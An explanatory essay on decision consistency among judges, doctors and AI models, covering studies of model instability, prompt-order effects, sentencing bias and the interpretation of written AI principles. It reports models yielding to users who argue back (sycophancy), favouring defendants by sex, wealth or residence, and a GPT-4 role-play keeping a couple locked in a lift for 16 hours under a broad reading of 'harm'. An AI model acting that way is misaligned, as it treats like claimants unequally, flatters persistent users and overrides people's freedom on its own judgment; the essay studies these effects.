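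The guidelines also made some unlike cases look alike. *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing* (2026) argues that they quantified nearly every aspect of the offence but almost entirely neglected the defendant's history, such as a traumatic upbringing or untreated mental illness. Two robbers could get the same sentencing range although one of them was seriously ill. Judges noticed this problem. As a senior Justice Department official, Stephen Trott had urged the commission in 1987 to leave judges little discretion. By 1994 he was a judge himself, and he wrote that "the cure is worse than the disease." In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of district judges thought the advisory system served the purposes of sentencing best, and 3% preferred the binding one. Judges have an interest in keeping their discretion, but they also see facts that the guidelines leave out.

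Sentencing guidelines in England and Wales have a more modest aim. The Sentencing Council's *A review of consistency in sentencing* says the council promotes consistency of approach by having judges follow the same steps in its guidelines. Judges who follow the same steps may still give different sentences, so a high rate of compliance wouldn't show that similar cases get similar sentences.

### What random assignment can prove

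Comparisons between judges have been just as influential in asylum law. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared how often US officials and judges granted asylum to people of the same nationality. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

If clerks assign claims at random, luck can't plausibly explain the 83-point gap in Miami. If two judges each heard 100 claims and both granted 40% in the long run, their grant rates would differ by 14 percentage points or more only about one time in twenty. If the two Miami judges had similar caseloads, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of the claims.

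But random assignment doesn't show which judge was wrong or which applicants should have won. Similar grant rates don't prove agreement either, because two judges who each grant half their claims might disagree about every claim if they heard the same ones. The comparison also fails if assignment isn't random. For example, a judge who mostly hears people in detention will see more applicants without lawyers, and may grant fewer claims for that reason.

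TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, has used the same method to compare the judges in 159 federal courthouses. In five of them, the median prison sentence differed by more than 60 months between judges. In seven, all the judges had the same median, and in thirty more the medians were within six months of each other. So large gaps between judges are not inevitable. In an earlier report, *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, TRAC cautions that a difference between judges isn't automatically an unwarranted disparity, since judges need some discretion to fit a sentence to the case.

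Researchers in China compared the text of 5,839 robbery judgments and 12,243 theft judgments from 2018 to 2021. For each pair of cases, they measured how similar the facts and the judges' reasoning were, and how far apart the sentences were. Cases with similar facts generally got similar reasoning and similar sentences. But the reasoning was more consistent than the sentences, and this gap widened in complex cases, where the reasoning became more consistent and the sentences less so. An auditor who read only the opinions would therefore have overestimated how similar the outcomes were.

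Researchers can use this approach to look for inconsistency across a whole country, but it depends on text similarity, which can miss a single decisive fact. The judges also wrote the descriptions of the facts, and may have emphasised those that supported their sentences. Chinese courts have a particular reason to care about such comparisons because they use a "mandatory search for similar cases", a procedure that Xu (2025) highlights in *Rethinking China's emerging case law system*.

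### How often doctors agree

In medicine, researchers can ask two doctors to examine the same patient. The American Psychiatric Association did this before it published DSM-5, the 2013 edition of its manual of mental disorders. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart, and diagnosed the patient using the new criteria. Agreement, measured by kappa, depended heavily on the disorder.

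| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depression | 0.28 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 |

A kappa of 0.46 counted as "good" in the field trials but is only "moderate" by Landis and Koch's labels. The figure for depression is strikingly low, given that the diagnosis is so common and both clinicians had the same written criteria. Some of the disagreement may come from the patients, who can feel different a week later or tell the second interviewer something they didn't tell the first.

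Tissue samples remove that problem because a slide doesn't change. For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues had 115 US pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies. Overall, 75% of the readings matched the consensus of three experts. The match was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous. The experts had all agreed at first on only 75% of the slides, so they negotiated the consensus on some hard ones. Pathologists are therefore highly consistent on clear cases and very inconsistent on borderline ones, and an average over all slides would depend mostly on how many borderline ones the researchers had included.

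### How often doctors follow guidelines

Doctors who agree on a diagnosis may still treat it differently. To measure how well they follow guidelines, auditors turn each recommendation into an indicator that defines which patients are eligible and what care they should receive. They then use medical records to calculate the share of eligible cases in which patients received that care.

In the best-known US audit, *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (2003), McGlynn, Asch and colleagues used 439 indicators for 30 conditions and preventive care. They found that patients had received 55% of recommended care. The figure was 79% for cataracts and 11% for alcohol dependence. *CareTrack* (2012), a similar Australian audit by Runciman, Hunt and colleagues, used 522 indicators for 22 conditions and found that adults received appropriate care in 57% of eligible encounters.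 In a 2018 Australian audit of children's care by Braithwaite, Hibbert and colleagues, the figure was 60%. The audits used different indicators, so the small differences between their results mean little.

Adherence of 55% could mean a lot of inconsistency. If the omissions were random among eligible patients, two patients who should both have received a treatment would be treated differently about half the time. But we can't tell from the score whether the omissions were random. Doctors who always gave one recommended drug and never gave another would also score about 50%, despite being perfectly consistent.

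Some omissions are justified, because the patient doesn't want the treatment or has a medical reason to avoid it. Persell, Dolan and colleagues (2010), in *Frequency of Inappropriate Medical Exceptions to Quality Measures*, had doctors record their medical reasons for not following a recommendation and other doctors review those reasons. The reviewers judged 94% of the 614 exceptions appropriate. This is reassuring about the departures doctors explain, but the records wouldn't include omissions that nobody noticed.

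Cabana, Rand and colleagues reviewed 76 studies in *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (1999) and found other causes. Some doctors hadn't heard of the guideline or didn't know its details. Others disagreed with it, doubted that it would help their patients, or found old habits hard to change. Doctors also faced practical obstacles, such as lack of time. An on-screen reminder could help a doctor who forgot the guideline, but it would do little for one who thinks the guideline is wrong.

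Whether patients do better when doctors follow guidelines depends on the recommendation. Peterson, Roe and colleagues (2006) studied about 65,000 patients with heart attacks or related conditions in 350 US hospitals. In the quarter of hospitals with the highest adherence, 4.2% of patients died in hospital, compared with 6.3% in the lowest quarter. After adjustment for differences between patients, each 10-point increase in adherence went with 10% lower odds of death. Hospitals that follow guidelines closely may be better in other ways too, so adherence may not explain the whole difference.

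Fonarow, Abraham and colleagues (2007) checked whether the standard measures of good heart failure care were linked to how patients fared in the two to three months after they left hospital. None was clearly linked to fewer deaths, and only one, prescribing a drug that relaxes the blood vessels, was linked to fewer deaths and readmissions combined. Some of the others recorded only that staff had given advice, such as to stop smoking. A hospital could raise its score on these by ticking a box for every patient, which would make its records more uniform without changing anyone's treatment.

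## How consistent AI decisions are

If one AI system decided every late claim in the country, no claimant's result would depend on which official opened the file. But the system could still treat like claims differently. Its answer might change when someone runs the same file again, rewords it or mentions the claimant's sex. Researchers have measured these effects mostly on older models, so their figures may not apply to newer ones.

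### Running the same case again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 hard disputes from US federal appeals courts. In each one, a judge had dissented from the majority's choice of winner. They had a model summarise the facts and each side's best arguments, and change the names so that other models wouldn't recognise the case. Three models then decided every dispute 20 times at a temperature of 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same winner all 20 times in 89% of the disputes, GPT-4o in 57%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in about half.

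This test is strict because even one differing answer in twenty counts as a failure. GPT-4o and Gemini had many failures of roughly that size. Two of the twenty runs, chosen at random, will disagree 10% of the time if the model splits 19 to 1, and 44% of the time if it splits 14 to 6.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same dispute. None of the legal analysis was unsound, but the model had weighed the arguments differently on different runs. In one dispute about commercial speech, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it didn't. Someone who read only one answer would have had no reason to suspect that the next run might go the other way.

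The three models mostly gave mixed answers on different disputes, even though all 500 had divided a panel of judges. Only 24 disputes produced mixed answers from all three, and about 11 or 12 would have done so by chance. If an office re-runs its claims to find the ambiguous ones, mixed answers may therefore reflect the model more than the claim.

Models vary much less on questions of legal knowledge. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) summarises an experiment that ran a set of legal tasks 1,000 times each on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with settings chosen to minimise variation. These are the ranges across the four models.

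| Task | Consistency, simple version | Consistency, complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying legal principles to new facts | 62–92% | 17–61% |
| Finding and citing legal authorities | 21–75% | below 26% |

The low figures look worse than they are, because an answer counted as consistent only if both the outcome and the reasoning matched. Two runs that found the same contract clause unenforceable for different reasons would count as inconsistent, so a score of 17% doesn't mean that the outcome changed in the other 83% of runs. But deciding whether someone had good cause for a late claim is much more like applying principles to new facts than answering a multiple-choice question, so a model's near-perfect score on legal knowledge gives a benefit office little reason to expect consistent decisions.

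Newer models have done better, though on different tasks. In one test from *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, the contract study from September 2026, models got an identical request twelve times. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same label every time on all 30 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 29 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 24. *TESSA* (2026) put 100 scenarios about the EU's AI Act to ChatGPT three times each and found stable answers on 98. Three runs can miss variation in any one scenario, but with 98 out of 100 stable, the answers to most scenarios must have been very steady.

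Neither result shows how consistent these models would be on the 500 appeals. Reading a contract is usually enough to tell whether it mentions a certain obligation, but the appeals were chosen because judges couldn't agree on them.

### Why a temperature of 0 is not enough

The three models gave mixed answers to the appeals even at a temperature of 0, which rules out sampling as the cause. Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. msuiche gives an example in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is too small to register. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

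The order of the additions must also change from one run to the next. One common theory was that this happens because many processors work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Thinking Machines rejected this as the main cause and blamed changes in the number of other people using the service. A commercial server handles many customers' requests together in a batch. When the batch size changes, the software can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different probabilities for the next token.

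Usually this has no effect, because one token is much more likely than the others. But if two are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then builds the rest of its answer on a different word. Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B and got 80 different texts, which all matched for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge. Different texts can still contain the same decision, so this experiment doesn't show how often a verdict would change. But the result of a very close claim could depend on how busy the server was, which has nothing to do with the claim.

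### Asking in a different way

In the contract study, the researchers also asked the same question in four formats. Each contract came with 17 statements, and the models had to label a statement as supported by the contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. The researchers picked one statement per contract. They showed it alone, showed it with the other 16 but asked only about that one, or asked for all 17 labels with the chosen statement either first or last. The contract and the correct label stayed the same. Each model answered three times in each format, so it gave twelve answers per chosen statement.

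| Model | Right all 12 times | Same wrong label all 12 times | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 2 | 9 |

GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of these four models, giving the same label every time for 28 of the 30 statements, but six of those labels were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was consistent on 25 statements, and one of those labels was wrong. An office that chose its model by consistency alone would have picked GPT-6 Astra, even though it repeated more errors than Claude Sonnet 5.

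Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent when the format of the request varied. It gave the same label all twelve times on 29 statements when the request was identical, but on only 23 when the format varied. The number fell from 30 to 27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 24 to 22 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The sample is small, and only Sonnet's drop is too large to attribute to chance.

Changes like these can fail to show up in an accuracy score. When the researchers also showed the small model Qwen 3.5 9B the other statements, it changed 15 of its 90 answers, but eight changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, so its total rose by only one. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 14 of 90 answers when the chosen statement's label had to come last instead of first, and its score fell because twelve of those changes were from right to wrong.

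A model may also pick a different winner when the parties' arguments are presented in a different order. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 appeals from the US, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had divided the judges. They ran 20 set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the set-up.

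Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same input. Suttle and Lillis measured how often each model gave its most common answer to a case when it saw only the facts and the legal question. If a model gives that answer 92% of the time on average, we can estimate that two such runs would disagree between 8% and 15% of the time, depending on whether the variation is concentrated in a few cases or spread evenly across all of them.

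| Model | Usual answer, no arguments | Expected disagreement between two runs | Winner changed when order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 3–6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 93% | 7–13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 8–15% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88% | 12–21% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 72% | 28–40% | 58% |

Suttle and Lillis conclude that in almost all cases the order matters much more than ordinary instability. That seems right for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Small. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, though, 11% is no more than we would expect from running the same request twice. This comparison is rough, because the models might vary more or less once they have arguments to read. Mistral Small also clearly favored whoever came second, who won 65% of the time. GPT-5 nano had no such preference, but its winner changed about as often as it would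 have if chosen by coin toss.

Several researchers have tested how the wording of prompts affects models' legal judgments and drawn pessimistic conclusions. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) had models judge how legal texts apply to facts, and found that subtle changes in the prompt could shift their answers. Even the models that best matched human readers predicted people's judgments poorly. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which systematically varied the questions across 138 insurance scenarios, also advises caution. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

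Stronger models aren't always sensitive to a prompt's wording. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran tested GPT-5 on a road accident case, rewording the prompt to reveal that the model was in an experiment and to direct its attention to how sympathetic each party was. Its decisions stayed exactly the same, though this was only one case.

### Details that should not count

Another kind of test changes a fact that ought to make no difference, rather than the wording. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) altered details in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. It tested 65 kinds of detail in 177,100 versions of the cases, leaving out cases in which the law makes the altered detail relevant. For example, a defendant's occupation normally shouldn't affect the sentence, but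 it may matter if the crime was accepting bribes.

At a temperature of 0, the average model changed its decision in more than 15% of cases when one of these details changed. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs. To find out whether the details mattered, Hu and colleagues checked whether each one consistently lengthened or shortened sentences. In 14 of 15 models, they found more such effects than chance could explain.

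The effects often resembled known patterns in human sentencing. When the defendant's sex affected a model's decisions, they were generally more lenient towards women. When household registration affected them, they tended to be harsher on people registered in the countryside. The defendant's wealth affected 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age affected only one.

The level of the court was one of the most influential details. Hu and colleagues point out that higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model may have learned to associate them with longer sentences. That would be a reasonable basis for a guess if only the court were known, but the model also had a description of the crime.

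The models with the most consistent decisions tended to show more biases. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may hide bias, which makes sense statistically. If prison sentences for the same crime vary by years from run to run, a consistent two-month difference between men and women is hard to detect, though it still adds up over thousands of cases. An office that makes its system more consistent may therefore discover biases the system already had.

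Most of the models in this study were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering. Their sentences were also off by more than five years on average, so the models are too inaccurate to use in real sentencing. The results justify testing newer models for the same effects, but they can't be used to estimate how large those effects would be.

Some AI inconsistency has identifiable triggers, such as a change in the order of the parties or in a defendant's wealth. Once auditors know about a trigger, they can look for it. The 1,000-run study argues that human inconsistency follows patterns, while AI inconsistency is random noise without identifiable triggers. That may be true for identical requests, which the study tested.

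### Better arguments for the same claim

Two claimants with the same facts may also send in very different letters. A good letter can mention something relevant that a weaker one leaves out, and the system should take that into account. But the system might also wrongly favor the better-written letter even when both give the same relevant information.

Suttle and Lillis measured how much the quality of advocacy affects decisions by having four models act as advocates. Each wrote arguments for both sides of the 15 appeals, and the researchers paired arguments from different advocates at random. An advocate was therefore as likely to have the better side as the worse one. If the quality of the advocacy made no difference, each would have won about half the time.

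The stronger advocate usually won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on which model was the judge. The gap was much larger when the best advocate faced the weakest. The better advocate won about two thirds of these contests when the judge was Gemini 3 Pro with a large reasoning budget, and about 90% when it was the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek 3.1.

To test whether the stronger advocates won because of the content of their arguments, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. If weaker advocates lost because they had missed good points, this should have narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed slightly for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Suttle and Lillis also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, with only one side given the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all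 eight match-ups, usually by a small margin. So the content of the arguments matters, but it seems to explain only part of the stronger advocates' advantage.

A judge that is hard to persuade isn't necessarily a good one. GPT-5 nano, on its minimal setting, favoured the stronger advocates less than almost any other judge. But when Suttle and Lillis showed it a single argument, written by GPT-5.1 for the side it had previously rejected, it changed its answer 82% of the time, compared with 7% to 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Apparently GPT-5 nano had been unable to tell which of the two arguments was better in the earlier test.

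Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also fairly firm in this test, switching 11% to 18% of the time. But when the researchers presented the same argument as a user's reply to its earlier decision, it switched 55% to 66% of the time. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency models pick up in training to agree with the user. The benefit office's system therefore shouldn't handle an appeal as a chat in which a refused claimant argues back, because claimants who kept arguing would do better than equally deserving ones who accepted the first answer.

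### The same cases as human judges

We can compare AI and human consistency fairly only when both have decided the same cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested AI on a war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students.

The defendant was a fictional senior officer who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. A trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes, and his appeal depended on whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at them. The experiment varied the precedent participants received and how sympathetic the defendant was, though only the precedent was supposed to affect their decisions. Some participants received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported overturning it. The sympathetic defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while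 the unsympathetic one mocked the court.

The judges did roughly the opposite. They were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic man, and the precedent had no statistically significant effect on them. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. Sympathy had almost no effect, but GPT-4o was 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent supported overturning it. The students behaved much like GPT-4o.

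GPT-4o and the judges differed most clearly when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, compared with about 40% of the judges. It followed the precedent against conviction less often, still upholding the conviction in about three quarters of its runs. Neither precedent was binding, so this wasn't a legal error, but the model did give mixed answers to identical files.

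GPT-4o may also have missed some cues about sympathy because the trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it, so it worked from summaries. Posner and Saran later repeated the experiment with models that could process the full documents. Gemini 3 Pro followed the precedent and ignored sympathy. Llama 4 Scout responded to both. GPT-4.1 responded to sympathy at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.7 it did not, and it tended to do the opposite of what the precedent suggested.

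Posner and Saran don't conclude that the models are better judges. They note that GPT-4o decided like students, whom few people would trust to run a court, and that experienced judges may have good reasons to depart from the law. This is a fair warning about formal rule-following. But if remorse after the war is legally irrelevant, the judges decided like cases differently, and their experience doesn't make that consistent. Posner and Saran mention one possible defence of the judges, that remorse might be evidence of what the defendant intended at the time.

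*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeats the comparison with a more ordinary dispute, over a road accident. A woman suffered $750,000 worth of pain and other non-financial harm while a friend was driving. Nebraska law let her recover all of it, but Kansas law capped the amount at $250,000. The accident happened in one of these states, and both friends lived in the other. Some participants decided the case as a Wyoming court, which follows a firm rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. Others decided it as a South Dakota court, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Posner and Saran took this to mean the state where both friends lived.

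| Decision-maker | Applied the expected state's law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 US federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The case had eight versions, which also varied in whether the driver or the injured woman was more sympathetic. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times at a temperature of 1.0 and never gave a different answer to the same version. The judges who received the same version were unanimous for only two of the eight. Sympathy didn't affect any of the models' decisions, even though one of the friends was a paramedic in some versions and a drug dealer in others. It didn't affect the judges' decisions this time either.

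Many judges seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31% applied Kansas law, compared with an expected 46%, and they avoided it more under South Dakota's flexible standard than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran doubt that all of these decisions were errors. South Dakota's standard lists several connections for courts to consider, including where the injury happened, and one judge carefully explained why those connections pointed to Kansas. Some of the judges' disagreement in the South Dakota versions may therefore have been defensible, and GPT-5 answered an open question the same way every time.

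Repeated answers from one model are also more likely to match than answers from 61 different people. Twenty-five runs of GPT-5 are more like asking one judge the same question 25 times, as Posner and Saran acknowledge. The experiment shows that sending every such case to GPT-5 would produce more uniform results than dividing the cases among these judges, but not that GPT-5 is more consistent than an individual judge, because each judge decided only once.

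### Switching to another model

Differences between models are a fairer comparison for differences between judges. In the accident case, GPT-4.1 applied the law of the friends' home state every time. It scored 50% because that was the expected answer in every South Dakota case and the wrong one in every Wyoming case, not because it was guessing. If a Wyoming court replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, every case like this would have the opposite outcome, although both models are perfectly consistent on such cases.

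Models also disagreed with each other about the 500 appeals. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same winner 79% of the time, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with each of them about 70% to 72% of the time. Switching from one of these models to another would therefore have changed the winner in about 21% to 30% of the appeals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave mixed answers across repeated runs in only about 11%, so replacing it with another model would have changed more outcomes than running it again.

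The models agreed with each other much more than with the courts, whose decisions they matched only 46% to 54% of the time. The models may have learned similar patterns from similar training texts, or the summaries may have made one side look stronger than it had in court. If an office runs a claim through several models and they all agree, the agreement may come from a shared bias.

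## Writing rules and using past cases so that AI decides alike

Replacing one model with another can change a claimant's result, partly because "good cause" leaves so much room for interpretation. The benefit office can reduce that room by writing a more precise rule or by showing the model how earlier claims were decided.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule states in advance which facts decide a case. For example, the office could accept any claim up to 120 days late from someone who spent at least 30 nights in hospital. A standard, such as "good cause", names a value or purpose and lets whoever applies it decide which facts matter.

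Two officials, or two models, will nearly always apply the 30-night rule the same way, including when it gives the wrong result. A claimant who was too ill to open letters, but stayed at home because the hospital had no free bed, doesn't qualify under the rule. Another claimant qualifies because he spent 30 nights in hospital with a broken leg, even though he kept up with all his other paperwork. An official who asks whether each claimant had good cause could get both claims right, but another official asking the same question could get both wrong.

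Rules take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adds that vague wording helps drafters agree, because each can vote for the meaning they prefer. But courts can strike down a law that is too vague, as the US Supreme Court did in 1971 with a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies.

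A standard can also become more precise with use. Courts publish decisions and hear appeals, and lawmakers can amend a law that causes trouble, so a term like "good cause" gradually becomes more definite. He et al. argue that AI training has few comparable safeguards, which makes vague principles riskier in AI training than in law.

### Principles in AI training

In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. A model criticises and revises replies using a principle drawn at random from the list. Later, a model compares two replies and picks the one that better fits another randomly drawn principle, and the developer uses these choices for training. The method doesn't check whether a principle applies to the conversation, or which of several reasonable interpretations the model used.

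The meaning an AI gives a word in a rule can greatly affect its decision. He and colleagues reproduce a dialogue in which GPT-4 plays a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. During an imagined epidemic, it kept a couple locked in the lift for 16 hours because they might catch the virus outside. It interpreted "harm" to include the risk of infection, and decided that this risk outweighed the harm of imprisoning them.

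In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) study the same freedom in annotators, the people or models who choose between replies, and call it alignment discretion. Suppose a user asks how to find an old friend's address. Helpfulness and privacy favour different replies, so the annotator has to rank the two principles even if nobody has written a ranking down.

Buyl and colleagues examined two collections of human choices used in training. They concluded that the annotators had too much discretion, and that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from people in how they used discretion. A developer who replaces human annotators with a model may therefore change the standard even if the principles stay the same.

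### Fifty-six rules and five judges

To measure how much such principles leave open to interpretation, He and colleagues took 56 of them from Claude's 2023 constitution and reworded them as rules for a reply. Five open models then judged whether replies in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, followed the rules. The researchers compared all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations and tested the five most contentious on a set of 5,000 that included those 1,000.

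For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Splits can be this common even when each judge rarely departs from the usual answer. If five judges each independently departed from it 13% of the time, they would fail to be unanimous in about half of the conversations.

But some rules divided the panel deeply. The most divisive rule required a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The panel split on it in 94% of conversations, and the average entropy of its votes was 0.81. A 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.72, so the models must have split 3–2 in about half of all conversations.

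One likely reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with equality. A pasta recipe doesn't "clearly recognize" any right, so a judge applying the rule literally would fail it, while a judge who thinks the rule is meant to prevent discriminatory replies would pass it. If so, the models disagreed less about equality than about what the rule requires of replies on other subjects. A developer could avoid much of this disagreement by stating when each rule applies.

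### Telling the models how to read

One remedy is to leave the rule unchanged and prescribe an interpretive strategy, a stated method for reading it. Suppose a rule excuses claimants who "were in hospital", and a father spent a month at his child's hospital bedside. In ordinary language, "in hospital" means being there as a patient, so a literal reading excludes him. The rule's purpose is presumably to excuse people who couldn't deal with their post, so a reading based on purpose may include him.

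He and colleagues adapted twelve strategies, mostly from a handbook of legal interpretation by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. The five models judged the conversations again with one strategy at a time in their prompts. These are the average entropies for the five most contentious rules.

| What the reply must do | No strategy | Literal words | Purpose | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
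| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Prescribing a strategy usually reduced disagreement, but a lot remained. He and colleagues find no strategy that is best everywhere. For the rules on equality and human control, the best was to treat anything the rule doesn't list as deliberately left out. For the rule on humanity's benefit, it was to give every word some effect, which also reduced entropy for all five rules. That strategy would therefore be sensible to try first. But prescribing a strategy can also create disagreement in conversations where the panel had been unanimous.

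Allowing fewer strategies can increase disagreement, though they reason that it can't. Suppose a reply would pass under eleven of the twelve readings and fail under one. If the developer permits only the dissenting reading and one of the others, the split goes from 11–1 to 1–1. Prescribing a single reading avoids this if the models follow it.

The choice of strategy also changes the outcomes. When He and colleagues looked at conversations where the literal and purposive readings gave opposite verdicts, all five models leaned towards the purposive one by default, though this varied by rule. So a developer who doesn't prescribe a strategy still gets a particular way of reading.

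### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy is to reword the rules. He and colleagues had a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge each conversation under all twelve strategies, as if it were twelve judges. They picked the five rules whose verdicts depended most on the strategy and had a smaller model rewrite them. In the more successful version, they trained the smaller model with a reward that gave 80% of its weight to agreement between the twelve readings and 20% to staying close to the original text.

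Seven people then scored how well each rewrite kept the original meaning, from −1 (significantly changed) to 1 (mostly preserved). The wordings in the table are shortened.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 | 0.43 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, family and property | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 | 0.71 |
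| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 | 0.67 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 | 1.00 |

Entropy would be 0.413 if one of the twelve readings disagreed with the other eleven in every conversation, and 0.033 if that happened in about one conversation in twelve. The drop from 0.413 to 0.033 is much larger than the improvement from any strategy, although the two experiments measured different kinds of disagreement.

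The first three rewrites turn commands into prohibitions. The original rule on torture arguably requires every reply to speak out against it. Under the new rule, a pasta recipe complies by not mentioning torture. The new rule is easier to apply because it demands less. (He and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning changed, but their discussion swaps the old and new wordings.) The reward for staying close to the original didn't prevent this because it counted changed characters, and this change takes only a few.

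In another version of the experiment, the smaller model had no such reward. It saw three difficult conversations and proposed ten new wordings at a time. The researchers kept whichever wording produced the least disagreement. The rule on long-term risks became a requirement to include at least one "safety-promoting song or rhyme". This wording probably survived because judges who interpret rules very differently can still agree on whether a reply contains a song. The seven annotators gave it a score of −0.86.

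A good meaning score doesn't show that the outcomes stayed the same. The annotators compared only the wordings, and entropy is zero whether all twelve readings pass a reply or all twelve fail it. An office that rewrites "good cause" should therefore decide a batch of old claims under both wordings and have someone read the claims whose outcomes differ.

It is also unclear whether rewriting the rules would help different models agree. The rules on torture and freedom of thought had split the five-model panel in only 24% and 21% of conversations, among the lowest rates. The equality rule had split the panel most, yet it was one of the rules Qwen2.5-32B applied most consistently under different strategies. So disagreement between models can have causes other than the strategies He and colleagues tested, and a wording that makes one model more consistent may not do the same for another.

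### Testing a longer specification

A longer document can settle more questions, but its parts can also conflict. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a detailed description of how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weak points in the Model Spec by generating requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user who is about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

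Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. In more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

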